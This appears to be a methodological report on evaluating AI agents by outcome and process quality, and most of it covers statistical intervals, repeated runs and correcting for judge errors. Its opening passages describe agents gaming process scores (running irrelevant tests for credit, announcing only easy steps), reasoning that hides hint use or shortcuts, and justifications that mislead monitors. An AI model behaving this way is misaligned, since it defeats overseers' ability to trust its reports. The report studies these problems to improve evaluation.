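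The incident shows why it matters whether a process score is based on actions or on stated reasoning. An agent can dishonestly raise an action-based score, for example by running an irrelevant test to get credit for verification. But it still has to run something, and the evaluator can respond by requiring a test that exercises the changed code. An agent can raise a reasoning-based score just by describing the same actions differently. Some scores combine actions and reasoning. TQS, Li and colleagues' score for coding runs, partly rewards an agent for doing what it has just written it will do, so an agent trained directly on TQS could raise its score by announcing only the easiest steps.

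Stated reasoning can be incomplete or misleading even if nobody penalises it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that researchers had slipped into test questions, it mentioned them only 25% of the time on average. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some open models learned to take shortcuts while writing as though they were solving the problem when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. That penalty was not aimed at shortcuts.

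Ignoring the reasoning would still discard useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that a judge with access to an agent's reasoning could be far better at detecting shortcuts than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the opposite result from a more recent British test, in which a judge missed 19% of violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases. A plausible justification can evidently lead a judge to excuse an action it would otherwise have flagged.

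Evaluators can check how much a score depends on the agent's own account by removing other evidence. When Yan and colleagues hid the tool outputs, leaving the agent's messages, its tool calls and the finished test, the largest judge's AUC fell only from 0.728 to 0.718. Its scores apparently depended little on independent evidence of what had happened. They may be accurate for agents that weren't rewarded for high scores, but could become much less accurate if a developer started rewarding agents for them.

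Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage of its report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers who want to train on process quality could adopt a version of this policy by rewarding actions they can verify and using any score based on reasoning only for evaluation.

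## How much can quadrant counts from a few dozen tasks show?

Many agent benchmarks are small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, uses 33 tasks from AssistantBench, 45 from CORE-Bench Hard, and 50 each from SWE-bench and τ-bench. Fifty results may be enough to estimate a rough pass rate, but a quadrant analysis splits them into four groups, and the weak passes are often one of the smallest groups.

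Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each. It passes 35, of which 5 are weak, and 6 of its 15 failures are sound:

| | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| Weak passes, among all runs | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Weak passes, among passes | 5 of 35 | 14% | 6% to 29% |
| Sound failures, among failures | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |

Each interval shows which true rates fit the count reasonably well, if the tasks are a random sample of those the tester cares about. The true share of weak passes could be anywhere from one in sixteen to nearly one in three. Estimating that share to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 190 passes, or 270 tasks at this pass rate.

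If a second agent also passes 35 tasks but 10 of its passes are weak, its weak share is 29%, twice the first agent's. Treating the two sets of passes as independent samples, the 14-point difference has an interval of about −5 to +33 points, so the second agent could be much worse or slightly better. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 125 passes from each agent, or about 180 tasks per agent at this pass rate.

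Even the much larger AgentLens dataset becomes small when divided by model. Sahoo and colleagues rated 229 passes Ideal, 785 Solid and 122 Lucky, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex had only about 110 passes each. Their Lucky shares were 23.2% and 15.3%. The interval for that difference is about −2 to +18 points, so it's unclear which model has the higher underlying rate of Lucky passes.

An agent with no weak passes in ten could still have a true weak-pass rate near 30%. At that rate, all ten passes would be sound about 3% of the time, just above the 2.5% cutoff for a two-sided 95% interval. Lowering the interval's upper limit to about 10% takes about 35 passes, all of them sound, and lowering it to about 5% takes about 73.

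### Intervals for small counts

Evaluators who report an interval usually calculate it with the normal approximation:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ n)

where n is the number of passes. This assumes that observed shares fall around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, which is nearly right for large samples. For 5 weak passes in 35 it gives 3% to 26%, lower at both ends than the interval in the table. For 0 in 10 it gives 0% to 0%, the same false certainty as for an agent that passes every run.

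The formula fails because it calculates the interval's width from the observed share. When an agent happens to have too few weak passes, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow. An agent with a true rate of 10% will have no weak passes in ten about 35% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem with simulated evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each sample size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the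 time, and smaller samples gave worse results. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, also fell well short of 95%. With 0 weak passes in 10, it gives an interval of zero width, because every sample it draws contains only sound passes.

Two other methods did well. The first is the Wilson interval, which the table uses. It includes every true rate θ that satisfies

|share − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ × (1 − θ) ÷ n)

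The width now depends on the true rate being considered, so it doesn't shrink to nothing when the observed share is zero. Solving for θ gives

[share + z²/2n ± z × √(share × (1 − share)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The midpoint is what the tester would get by adding about two weak and two sound passes to the data. For 5 in 35 that is 17.8%, and the interval runs from 6.3% to 29.4%.

The second method is Bayesian. The tester starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After w weak and s sound passes, the distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + w, 1 + s). Here the middle 95% runs from 6.4% to 29.5%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. This method can also give the probability that one agent's rate is higher than another's. If 5 of one agent's 35 passes are weak and 10 of another's 35 are, there is a 92% chance that the second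 agent's true rate is higher. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't conclusive.

A Dirichlet distribution, which describes a set of shares that add up to 1, extends this to all four cells. Bowyer and colleagues use it for tables of true and false positives and negatives, which have the same structure as a quadrant table. The tester starts from Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) and adds the counts. With 30 sound passes, 5 weak passes, 6 sound failures and 9 weak failures, the result is Dirichlet(31, 6, 7, 10). The tester then draws several thousand sets of four shares from this distribution, calculates the quantity of interest for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results. This works even for measures that have no standard formula. The starting distribution is equivalent to adding four imaginary runs, one in each cell. These have little effect with 50 real runs, but with 10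 they would make up more than a quarter of the data.

The simulations favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same distribution the method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval needs no starting distribution and is the simpler choice for a single share.

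Small counts can still show large differences. In the example, 30 of the 36 sound runs passed (83%), compared with 5 of the 14 weak ones (36%). The interval for this 48-point difference is about 18 to 69 points. So these 50 runs are enough to show that process and outcome are related for this agent, as long as the process score doesn't include the outcome.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

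The interval of −5 to +33 points ignores any overlap between the two agents' tasks. If both attempted the same 50, some tasks were probably difficult for both, and comparing results task by task removes this shared variation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to do well on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, the reduction in variance should be a half, not the third given in the paper. The same error affects a later estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, which should be about 727.

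The saving can be even larger in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard.

The share of passes that are weak is hard to compare task by task, because the two agents may pass different tasks. A tester could include only the tasks that both passed, but there are fewer of these, and they may be easier than the rest. The tester could instead count weak passes out of all tasks, which gives 5 out of 50 for one agent and 10 out of 50 for the other. These counts can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where exactly one agent had a weak pass.

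With counts of 5 and 10 weak passes, the difference between the agents is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, however much their weak passes overlap. The case most favourable to finding a difference is that the second agent had weak passes on all five of the first agent's weak tasks, plus five more. Only those five extra tasks then distinguish the agents. If the agents were equally prone to weak passes, five differences would all be in the same direction 1 time in 16, so the p-value is 0.0625. If the agents' weak passes fell on entirely different tasks, the p-value would be about 0.30.

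Pairing also requires the tasks themselves to be the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would have given one agent the original version of each code project and the other a modified copy. The task labels matched, but a difference in results could have come from the modification.

### Why 250 runs can be worth 63

A tester might try to get more data by running each of the 50 tasks five times. Suppose the first agent passes 175 of its 250 runs and 25 of those passes are weak. The share of weak passes is still 14%, but the Wilson formula gives a much narrower interval of 10% to 20%.

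That interval is wrong if the agent behaves the same way on every run of a task. The 25 weak passes could be five runs each of the same five tasks, for example because the agent breaks the same rule each time. The extra runs would then add no information about how common such tasks are, and the right interval would still be 6% to 29%.

Real results tend to fall between full independence and exact repetition. The variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

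1 + (K − 1) × ρ

where K is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. The median ρ was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. At that correlation, 250 runs on 50 tasks carry as much information about new tasks as 63 independent ones. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

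The correct interval depends on whether the tester wants to generalise beyond the tasks tested, as most testers do. For a tester who cares only about those 99 problems, the same calculation gave intervals about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted differences in difficulty between problems as uncertainty. A company whose 50 test tasks are exactly the jobs it needs done is in the same position.

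Zhou and colleagues recommend resampling by task. With 50 tasks, the tester draws 50 at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculates the share of weak passes. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This method keeps related runs together but has the same weakness as other bootstraps when weak passes are rare. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that adjusting the normal approximation for grouping did not make it reliable for small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage, although here too the data came from the model it assumed.

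A simpler safeguard is to average each task's runs first, so that each task counts once. In a single run by Jarmak, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054. The whole gap came from a 0.300 lead on one task, where the other configuration had scored unusually low. Jarmak then ran both configurations three times on the five tasks and averaged each task's results, leaving five pairs. The lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the difference on the task with the low score disappeared.

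Different tasks may also be related, for instance by coming from the same code project. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In the AgentLens data, 1,136 passes came from only 47 tasks, an average of 24 per task. If the passes were independent, the interval for the Lucky rate of 10.7% would be about 9% to 13%. A correlation of only 0.1 within tasks should make that interval nearly twice as wide. Ten tasks produced 77 of the Lucky passes, which suggests that there is some correlation within tasks.

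### Many models, many cells

Eight models form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair in all four cells makes 112 comparisons. If the models were identical, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag five or six differences on average. A tester who searches the table for the largest gap will probably find one of these false alarms.

The simplest protection against chance findings is to choose one comparison before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester can correct for the number of comparisons, for example by dividing the 5% limit by 112 for 112 comparisons, or use a less strict method that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. With a few dozen tasks, a correction will often leave nothing significant in the smaller cells.

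Large benchmarks have this problem too. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that this was too few to reliably detect a gap of the observed size for four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten. The number rose to six pairs after allowing for questions on the same subject.

Smaller sets of tasks can sometimes reveal small differences between models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 tasks, pairing results by task and correcting for all 36 comparisons. Thirty-four of the 36 differences remained significant, including one of only 3.7 points. The study graded answers by how many criteria they met, which gives much more information per task than a yes-or-no event that occurs in a tenth of runs. A tester with few tasks may therefore learn more by comparing average process scores than by counting runs below a cut-off.

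*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes not declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. This cautious rule can miss real differences. If the second agent had 13 weak passes in 35, its interval of 23% to 54% would overlap the first agent's 6% to 29%, but the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 41 points, which excludes zero.

### More tasks or more runs?

With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

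[Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] ÷ K] ÷ N

where p is the agent's success probability on a task. More tasks reduce both parts of the variance, while more runs reduce only the second. Miller works through the case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. A budget of 250 runs then gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the pass rate |
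|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 125 | 2 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 5 | 4.8 points |
| 25 | 10 | 6.3 points |

The best way to estimate the average is to run as many tasks as possible, once each. With only 50 tasks, running each once gives a standard error of 7.1 points, and repeating them can't bring it below 4.1.

Repeated runs help less when an agent's results on each task are consistent. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, models passed or failed all five runs about 80% of the time, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. The models gave a single answer in each run, and agents that work over many steps may be less consistent. DeepSWE-preview, one of the software-repair agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, would have mixed results over five runs on about 37% of tasks, so repeated runs would help more with this agent.

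New tasks can also cost much more than new runs. Bowyer and colleagues cite a test of contract reading whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per task as

√(E[p(1 − p)] ÷ Var(p) × cost of a task ÷ cost of a run)

On that benchmark, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile once adding a new task costs more than about 3.5 runs. If a new task cost as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task would be about four.

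Another reason to repeat tasks is to measure consistency, which is impossible with one run per task. Two runs per task are enough for a useful estimate. Suppose an agent attempts each of 50 tasks twice, passes 70% of the 100 runs, and gets different results on 10 tasks. If p is the agent's chance of passing a given task, the chance that its two results differ is 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) across tasks is therefore about half of 20%, or 0.10, and the chance that a passed task passes again is (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 86%. The interval for the disagreement rate is 11% to 33%, which puts the chance of passing again between about 76% and 92% if we treat the 70% pass rate as exact. This range is rough, but much narrower than the 70% to 100% that one run per task would allow.

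A tester can also repeat only some of the tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time. If few of these 220 tasks get different results the second time, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much. On recorded results, this method gave narrower intervals than choosing runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The intervals cover only the 4,400 planned runs, not new tasks. The method is also less useful for small studies. If a tester with 50 tasks repeated 15 of them and found no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be 20%.

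*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a few pilot runs of every task to decide which tasks need more. Tasks with mixed results get the most extra runs, because chance has the largest effect on the average there.

In a quadrant analysis, rerunning the tasks that produced weak passes may be most informative, along with a few that produced sound passes for comparison. Running five tasks five more times each takes only 25 runs. The tester should exclude the original runs from the new pass rate, since the tasks were chosen because those runs passed.

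### When more tasks do not help

Hardy and colleagues studied a source of uncertainty that neither more tasks nor more runs can remove. Their data cover 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The figures for individual benchmarks come from the nine on the Leaderboard, which include almost 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds.

They measured ranking reliability, the share of the variation in relative scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the systems or models being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models themselves.

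The figures differ because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. A buyer choosing a complete system wants the ranking to reflect this, but someone asking which model is better in general does not. For models, reliability is

M ÷ (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

Here M is the variance between models, T is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, S is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has n tasks and s scaffolds. As n grows, the terms containing n shrink toward zero, but S/s stays the same. If S were twice M and the benchmark used two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 0.5, however many tasks were added.

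On the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test that already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. For claims about model rankings, a tester would do better to spend money on more scaffolds than on more tasks.

Drawing tasks from several benchmarks also helps when ranking models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number is spread across all nine. They estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set costs more than $47,000. A few dozen tasks can therefore contribute a good deal to a broad ranking when combined with tasks from other benchmarks.

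Reliability depends on how much the systems being compared differ, so the high figures for systems are consistent with the wide intervals for 50 tasks. If the true scores of a group of systems have a standard deviation of 20 points, a reliability of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 4.6 points. With an error that size, a benchmark can separate strong systems from weak ones, but not two systems a couple of points apart. The same benchmark would have a lower reliability for a group of very similar models.

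The figures for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

The study used only pass/fail results. Process scores could depend on the scaffold at least as much as those results do, because the scaffold determines which tools an agent has and what happens after an error. Sahoo and colleagues ran all eight of their models in OpenHands, so their Lucky rates describe those models in that scaffold. GPT-4o ranked third for the quality of its passes, but it might rank differently in another scaffold.

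### What a small study can report

A study of 50 tasks can report all four counts, so readers can calculate weak passes as a share of runs or of passes. It should give a Wilson or Bayesian interval for each share, state the number of tasks separately from the number of runs, and name the scaffold. For very small groups, the count alone may be better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The example has exactly 15 failures, so it just meets that minimum.

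The study should also report how large a difference it could have detected. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks once, their success probabilities are evenly spread, and the correlation between the two agents' probabilities is 0.5. A paired comparison of pass rates then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 points. With ten runs per task, that difference falls to about 14 points. If a difference of 5 points would change the decision, the study can't reliably detect it, and Jarmak recommends giving no verdict in such cases. Without this figure, a report of "no significant difference" could lead readers to think the agents are equally good.

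Some findings do not need a large sample. A single pass that depended on an untested function shows that the check has a gap, and the tester can fix the gap without knowing how common such passes are. If there are only five weak passes, the tester can read them all and describe what happened in each.

It would be fair to report that the two agents in the example each passed 35 of 50 tasks, and that 5 of the first agent's passes and 10 of the second's were weak. The second agent may be more prone to weak passes, but the study is too small to be sure.

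## How do grading errors and cut-offs move runs between quadrants?

The intervals in the previous section account for chance in the choice of tasks and runs, but not for runs placed in the wrong cell. Judges make mistakes, and a run's cell can also depend on where the evaluator sets the cut-off. Suppose the judge that found 5 weak passes among the first agent's 35 passes wrongly flags one sound pass in ten as weak. If all 35 passes were sound, that judge would still flag 3.5 of them on average, and would flag five or more about 27% of the time.

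### Why errors do not cancel in a small cell

When a judge sorts passes into weak and sound, its sensitivity is the share of weak passes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound passes that it leaves alone. Both measures rely on careful human readers to decide which passes are weak or sound, and those readers can also be wrong.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 passes, 5% of them are truly weak, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9:

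| | Truly weak | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 13.5% of the passes, nearly three times the true share, and only 40 of the 135 flagged passes (30%) are weak. Epidemiologists call that 30% the positive predictive value. With θ for the true share, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as

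sensitivity × θ ÷ [sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)]

The judge misses 10 weak passes but wrongly flags 95 sound ones, because there are 19 times as many sound passes as weak ones, so the errors don't cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error balance at only one true share of weak passes, (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one third for this judge. The flagged share is too high on average when the true share is below one third, and too low when it is above. Grading more runs makes the estimate of the 13.5% flagged share more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

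Grading errors also make agents look more alike. If 10% of a second agent's passes are truly weak, the judge flags 17% of all its passes. The second agent's rate of weak passes is twice the first agent's, but its flag rate is only about a quarter higher.

### Recovering the true share

The flagged share is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

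Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease testing:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.05, which matches the true 5%. The correction gives the right number of weak passes but does not identify which 40 of the 135 flagged runs are weak passes.

The formula needs the judge's error rates, which the tester has to estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that uncertainty in these estimates can make the corrected rate very imprecise when the condition is rare. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from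 the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

The corrected share can be negative. If the judge in the example happened to flag only 8% of passes, the formula would give −2.9%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) that this happens often. A tester can report a negative share as zero, but the negative value may also mean the estimated specificity is too low.

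### Combining the judge with human labels

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not need separate error rates. People label a random sample of passes that the judge has also graded. The tester calculates how much the judge overstates the share of weak passes in that sample, then subtracts this from the judge's figure for the remaining passes. If people find 10 weak passes in a sample of 200 and the judge flags 27, the judge overstates the share by 8.5 percentage points. If the judge also flags 13.5% of the remaining passes, the corrected estimate is 5%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the human labels less closely.

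Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled runs are a random subset. Applying their formulas to 1,000 judged passes and a further 200 that people also label gives these approximate intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
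| Judge alone, uncorrected | 13.5% | 11.4% to 15.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen, if the error rates were known exactly | 5% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated from the 200 | 5% | 0% to 11.8% |
| PPI | 5% | 0.2% to 9.8% |
| PPI++ | 5% | 2.2% to 7.8% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5% | 2.0% to 8.0% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it does not contain the true share. The tester would do almost as well ignoring the judge, because with PPI++ the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts help only about as much as 40 more human labels would.

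This judge is much more useful for a common category. The gain depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that figure is 0.49 if half of all passes are weak, but 0.20 if 5% are. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4, which makes a human-labeled sample as precise as one about one and a half times its size, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. A judge good enough to estimate a pass rate may therefore be nearly useless for counting weak passes.

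Other results are similar. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for their corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. *The RAT* (2026) considered adding up to 5,000 judge-graded answers to 200 human-graded ones, and concluded that large numbers of noisy labels cannot replace even a modest number of human labels when the judge raises many false alarms.

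### How many labels, and which runs?

Arawjo sets out a procedure for small studies that use a judge:

1. Tune the judge on separate data. Even adjusting its prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes its errors on those runs look smaller than they are.
2. Choose the runs for human labelling at random. When comparing agents on the same tasks, label the same tasks for every agent.
3. Label at least 30 runs per agent. The software's minimum of 15 items applies to these labels too.
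4. Calculate the squared correlation, and drop or improve the judge if it is below 0.2.
5. Correct the results however well the judge agrees with people.

The last step matters because a judge can have high agreement and still be consistently biased. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives in about 37% of tests. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.851 between ClawTrack's process judge and averaged human scores, which is good agreement, but uncorrected counts could still be biased.

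Thirty labels may be enough to correct an average score, but they are too few to correct the count in a rare quadrant. If 5% of passes are weak, a random sample of 30 passes will contain 1.5 weak ones on average, and 21% of such samples will contain none. A sample of 200 will contain about ten.

Lee and colleagues also arrive at about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. In their example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 30% of answers as correct. The corrected share is then exactly zero, so more than half of the interval lies below zero and gets cut off. Even with that part removed, their formula seems to give a width of about 13 points with 200 labels, so 200 is probably too few.

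The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labelled runs are not a random sample. For example, a tester might collect known weak passes from older studies because a random sample contains so few. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when weak passes are more common among the labelled runs than the new ones, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI becomes biased in that situation. Most of the labels should still go to sound passes, since false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

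### When the judge treats agents differently

The judge's error rates may differ between agents. Suppose 5% of each agent's passes are weak, but the judge marks down the second agent's terse style, so its specificity on that agent's runs is only 0.8. It will flag 23% of the second agent's passes. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives an estimate of 18.6% weak passes, so the second agent appears much worse than the first even though their true rates are the same.

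Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind because the judge was hardly better than chance at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its whole interval was above the true lead.

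Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. If these rates clearly differ between the models, or the judge is close to chance on either model, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better answer.

### What a cut-off does to a score

Even a perfectly accurate process score needs a cut-off to sort runs into quadrants. With ClawTrack's cut-off at 0.60, a pass that scores 0.59 counts as weak and one that scores 0.61 counts as sound, although their scores are almost the same. The pass at 0.61 is also in the same group as one at 0.95.

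Many of ClawTrack's runs probably have process scores close to the cut-off, since 18 of the 20 models averaged within 0.07 of it on the tasks without images or video. Suppose the process scores of an agent's passes follow a bell curve with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A cut-off of 0.55 would make 16% of the passes weak, a cut-off of 0.60 would make 31% weak, and a cut-off of 0.65 would make half weak.

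Random grading errors also inflate a small cell, even if the judge is equally likely to score too high or too low. With the line at 0.45, 2.3% of these passes are weak. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises this to 3.7%, because more runs are just above the line than just below it, so more move down across it than up.

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the classic statistical case against splitting scores. In a sample of 50 drawn from simulated data, two related measures had a statistically significant correlation of 0.30. Splitting one measure at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was not significant. Splitting both, as a quadrant table does, reduced it to 0.06, with 13 cases in each of two cells and 12 in each of the other two.

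This sample was somewhat unlucky, but some loss is normal. MacCallum and colleagues calculate that splitting one measure at the median reduces statistical power as much as discarding about 36% of the sample. The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the median. By their formula, a cut-off that separates the lowest tenth, roughly where AgentLens puts its Lucky passes, is equivalent to discarding about two thirds of the sample.

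Splitting scores at a cut-off can also create a relationship that isn't there. In another example, two related measures predicted a third, but the second measure added nothing once the first was known. Splitting both predictors at the median made the second appear to have a significant effect of its own. A tester could make the same mistake when using quadrants to check whether process scores help predict future success once outcome scores are known. A high process score might seem to help only because, within the group of "high" outcomes, the runs with better processes also had better outcomes.

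Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results adds another bias. The cancer-research guidance *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that a split at the median or another percentile fixed in advance introduces no bias, but warns against choosing the cut-off that gives the smallest p-value. An evaluator who tries many process cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates fragile passes from robust ones will partly be fitting noise, so the separation should look worse on new runs.

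### Errors shared between the two axes

Quadrant analyses are mainly interesting for the runs where outcome and process scores disagree, and these quadrants are especially sensitive to how errors in the two scores are related.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 runs are good on both outcome and process and the other 300 are bad on both, so there are no true weak passes or sound failures. If separate graders each make random mistakes on 10% of runs, the table will show about 90 false weak passes and 90 false sound failures. If one judge grades both axes and always gets both wrong at once, the table will show none, which is correct only because no run belongs in those cells. If the agent had 50 real weak passes and the judge rated both the result and the work as good because of a confident final message, those runs would be counted as sound passes.

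Real judges probably fall between these extremes. In ClawTrack, language models help grade both axes, although fixed checks also contribute to the outcome score. A tester can reduce the overlap by grading outcomes with code where possible, using a different judge for process, and hiding the result from that judge.

A faulty answer key causes errors that are harder to notice. Suppose 10 of 200 tasks have a wrong key, and the agent correctly solves 70% of tasks by sound work. The outcome check will fail about seven correct runs. If the process judge doesn't use the key, those runs will look like near misses, so an agent with 10 real near misses will seem to have about 17. If the judge uses the same key, the runs may look like ordinary weak failures instead, and the mistake will be hidden because the two scores agree.

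A run is falsely labelled a lucky pass when the outcome check is right but the reference procedure is wrong or incomplete, as with some of AgentLens's "divergent but valid" passes. Cao and colleagues also found τ-bench tasks with contradictory signals about what counted as success.

Rerunning a task repeats any error in its answer key, so a better sign of a bad key is several unrelated agents landing in the same unusual quadrant on that task. The tester should then check the key before drawing conclusions about the agents.

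### Better ways to report the scores

The simplest improvement is to plot every run's actual scores and draw the quadrant lines on top. Readers can then see whether the weak passes are a separate cluster or the lower edge of one large group. When the outcome is only pass or fail, two histograms of process scores, one for passes and one for failures, show the same thing. Any test of whether process predicts something else should use the actual scores rather than the quadrant labels.

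To count runs by quadrant, the evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and explain the choice. Wu and colleagues, for example, used 0.60 for evaluation but a stricter 0.65 for choosing training data, where a poor example could do more harm. The evaluator can also report the share of weak passes at several other cut-offs. If one agent has more weak passes at every reasonable cut-off, the choice hardly matters. If the agents' order changes with the cut-off, the evaluator should not rank them by weak passes.

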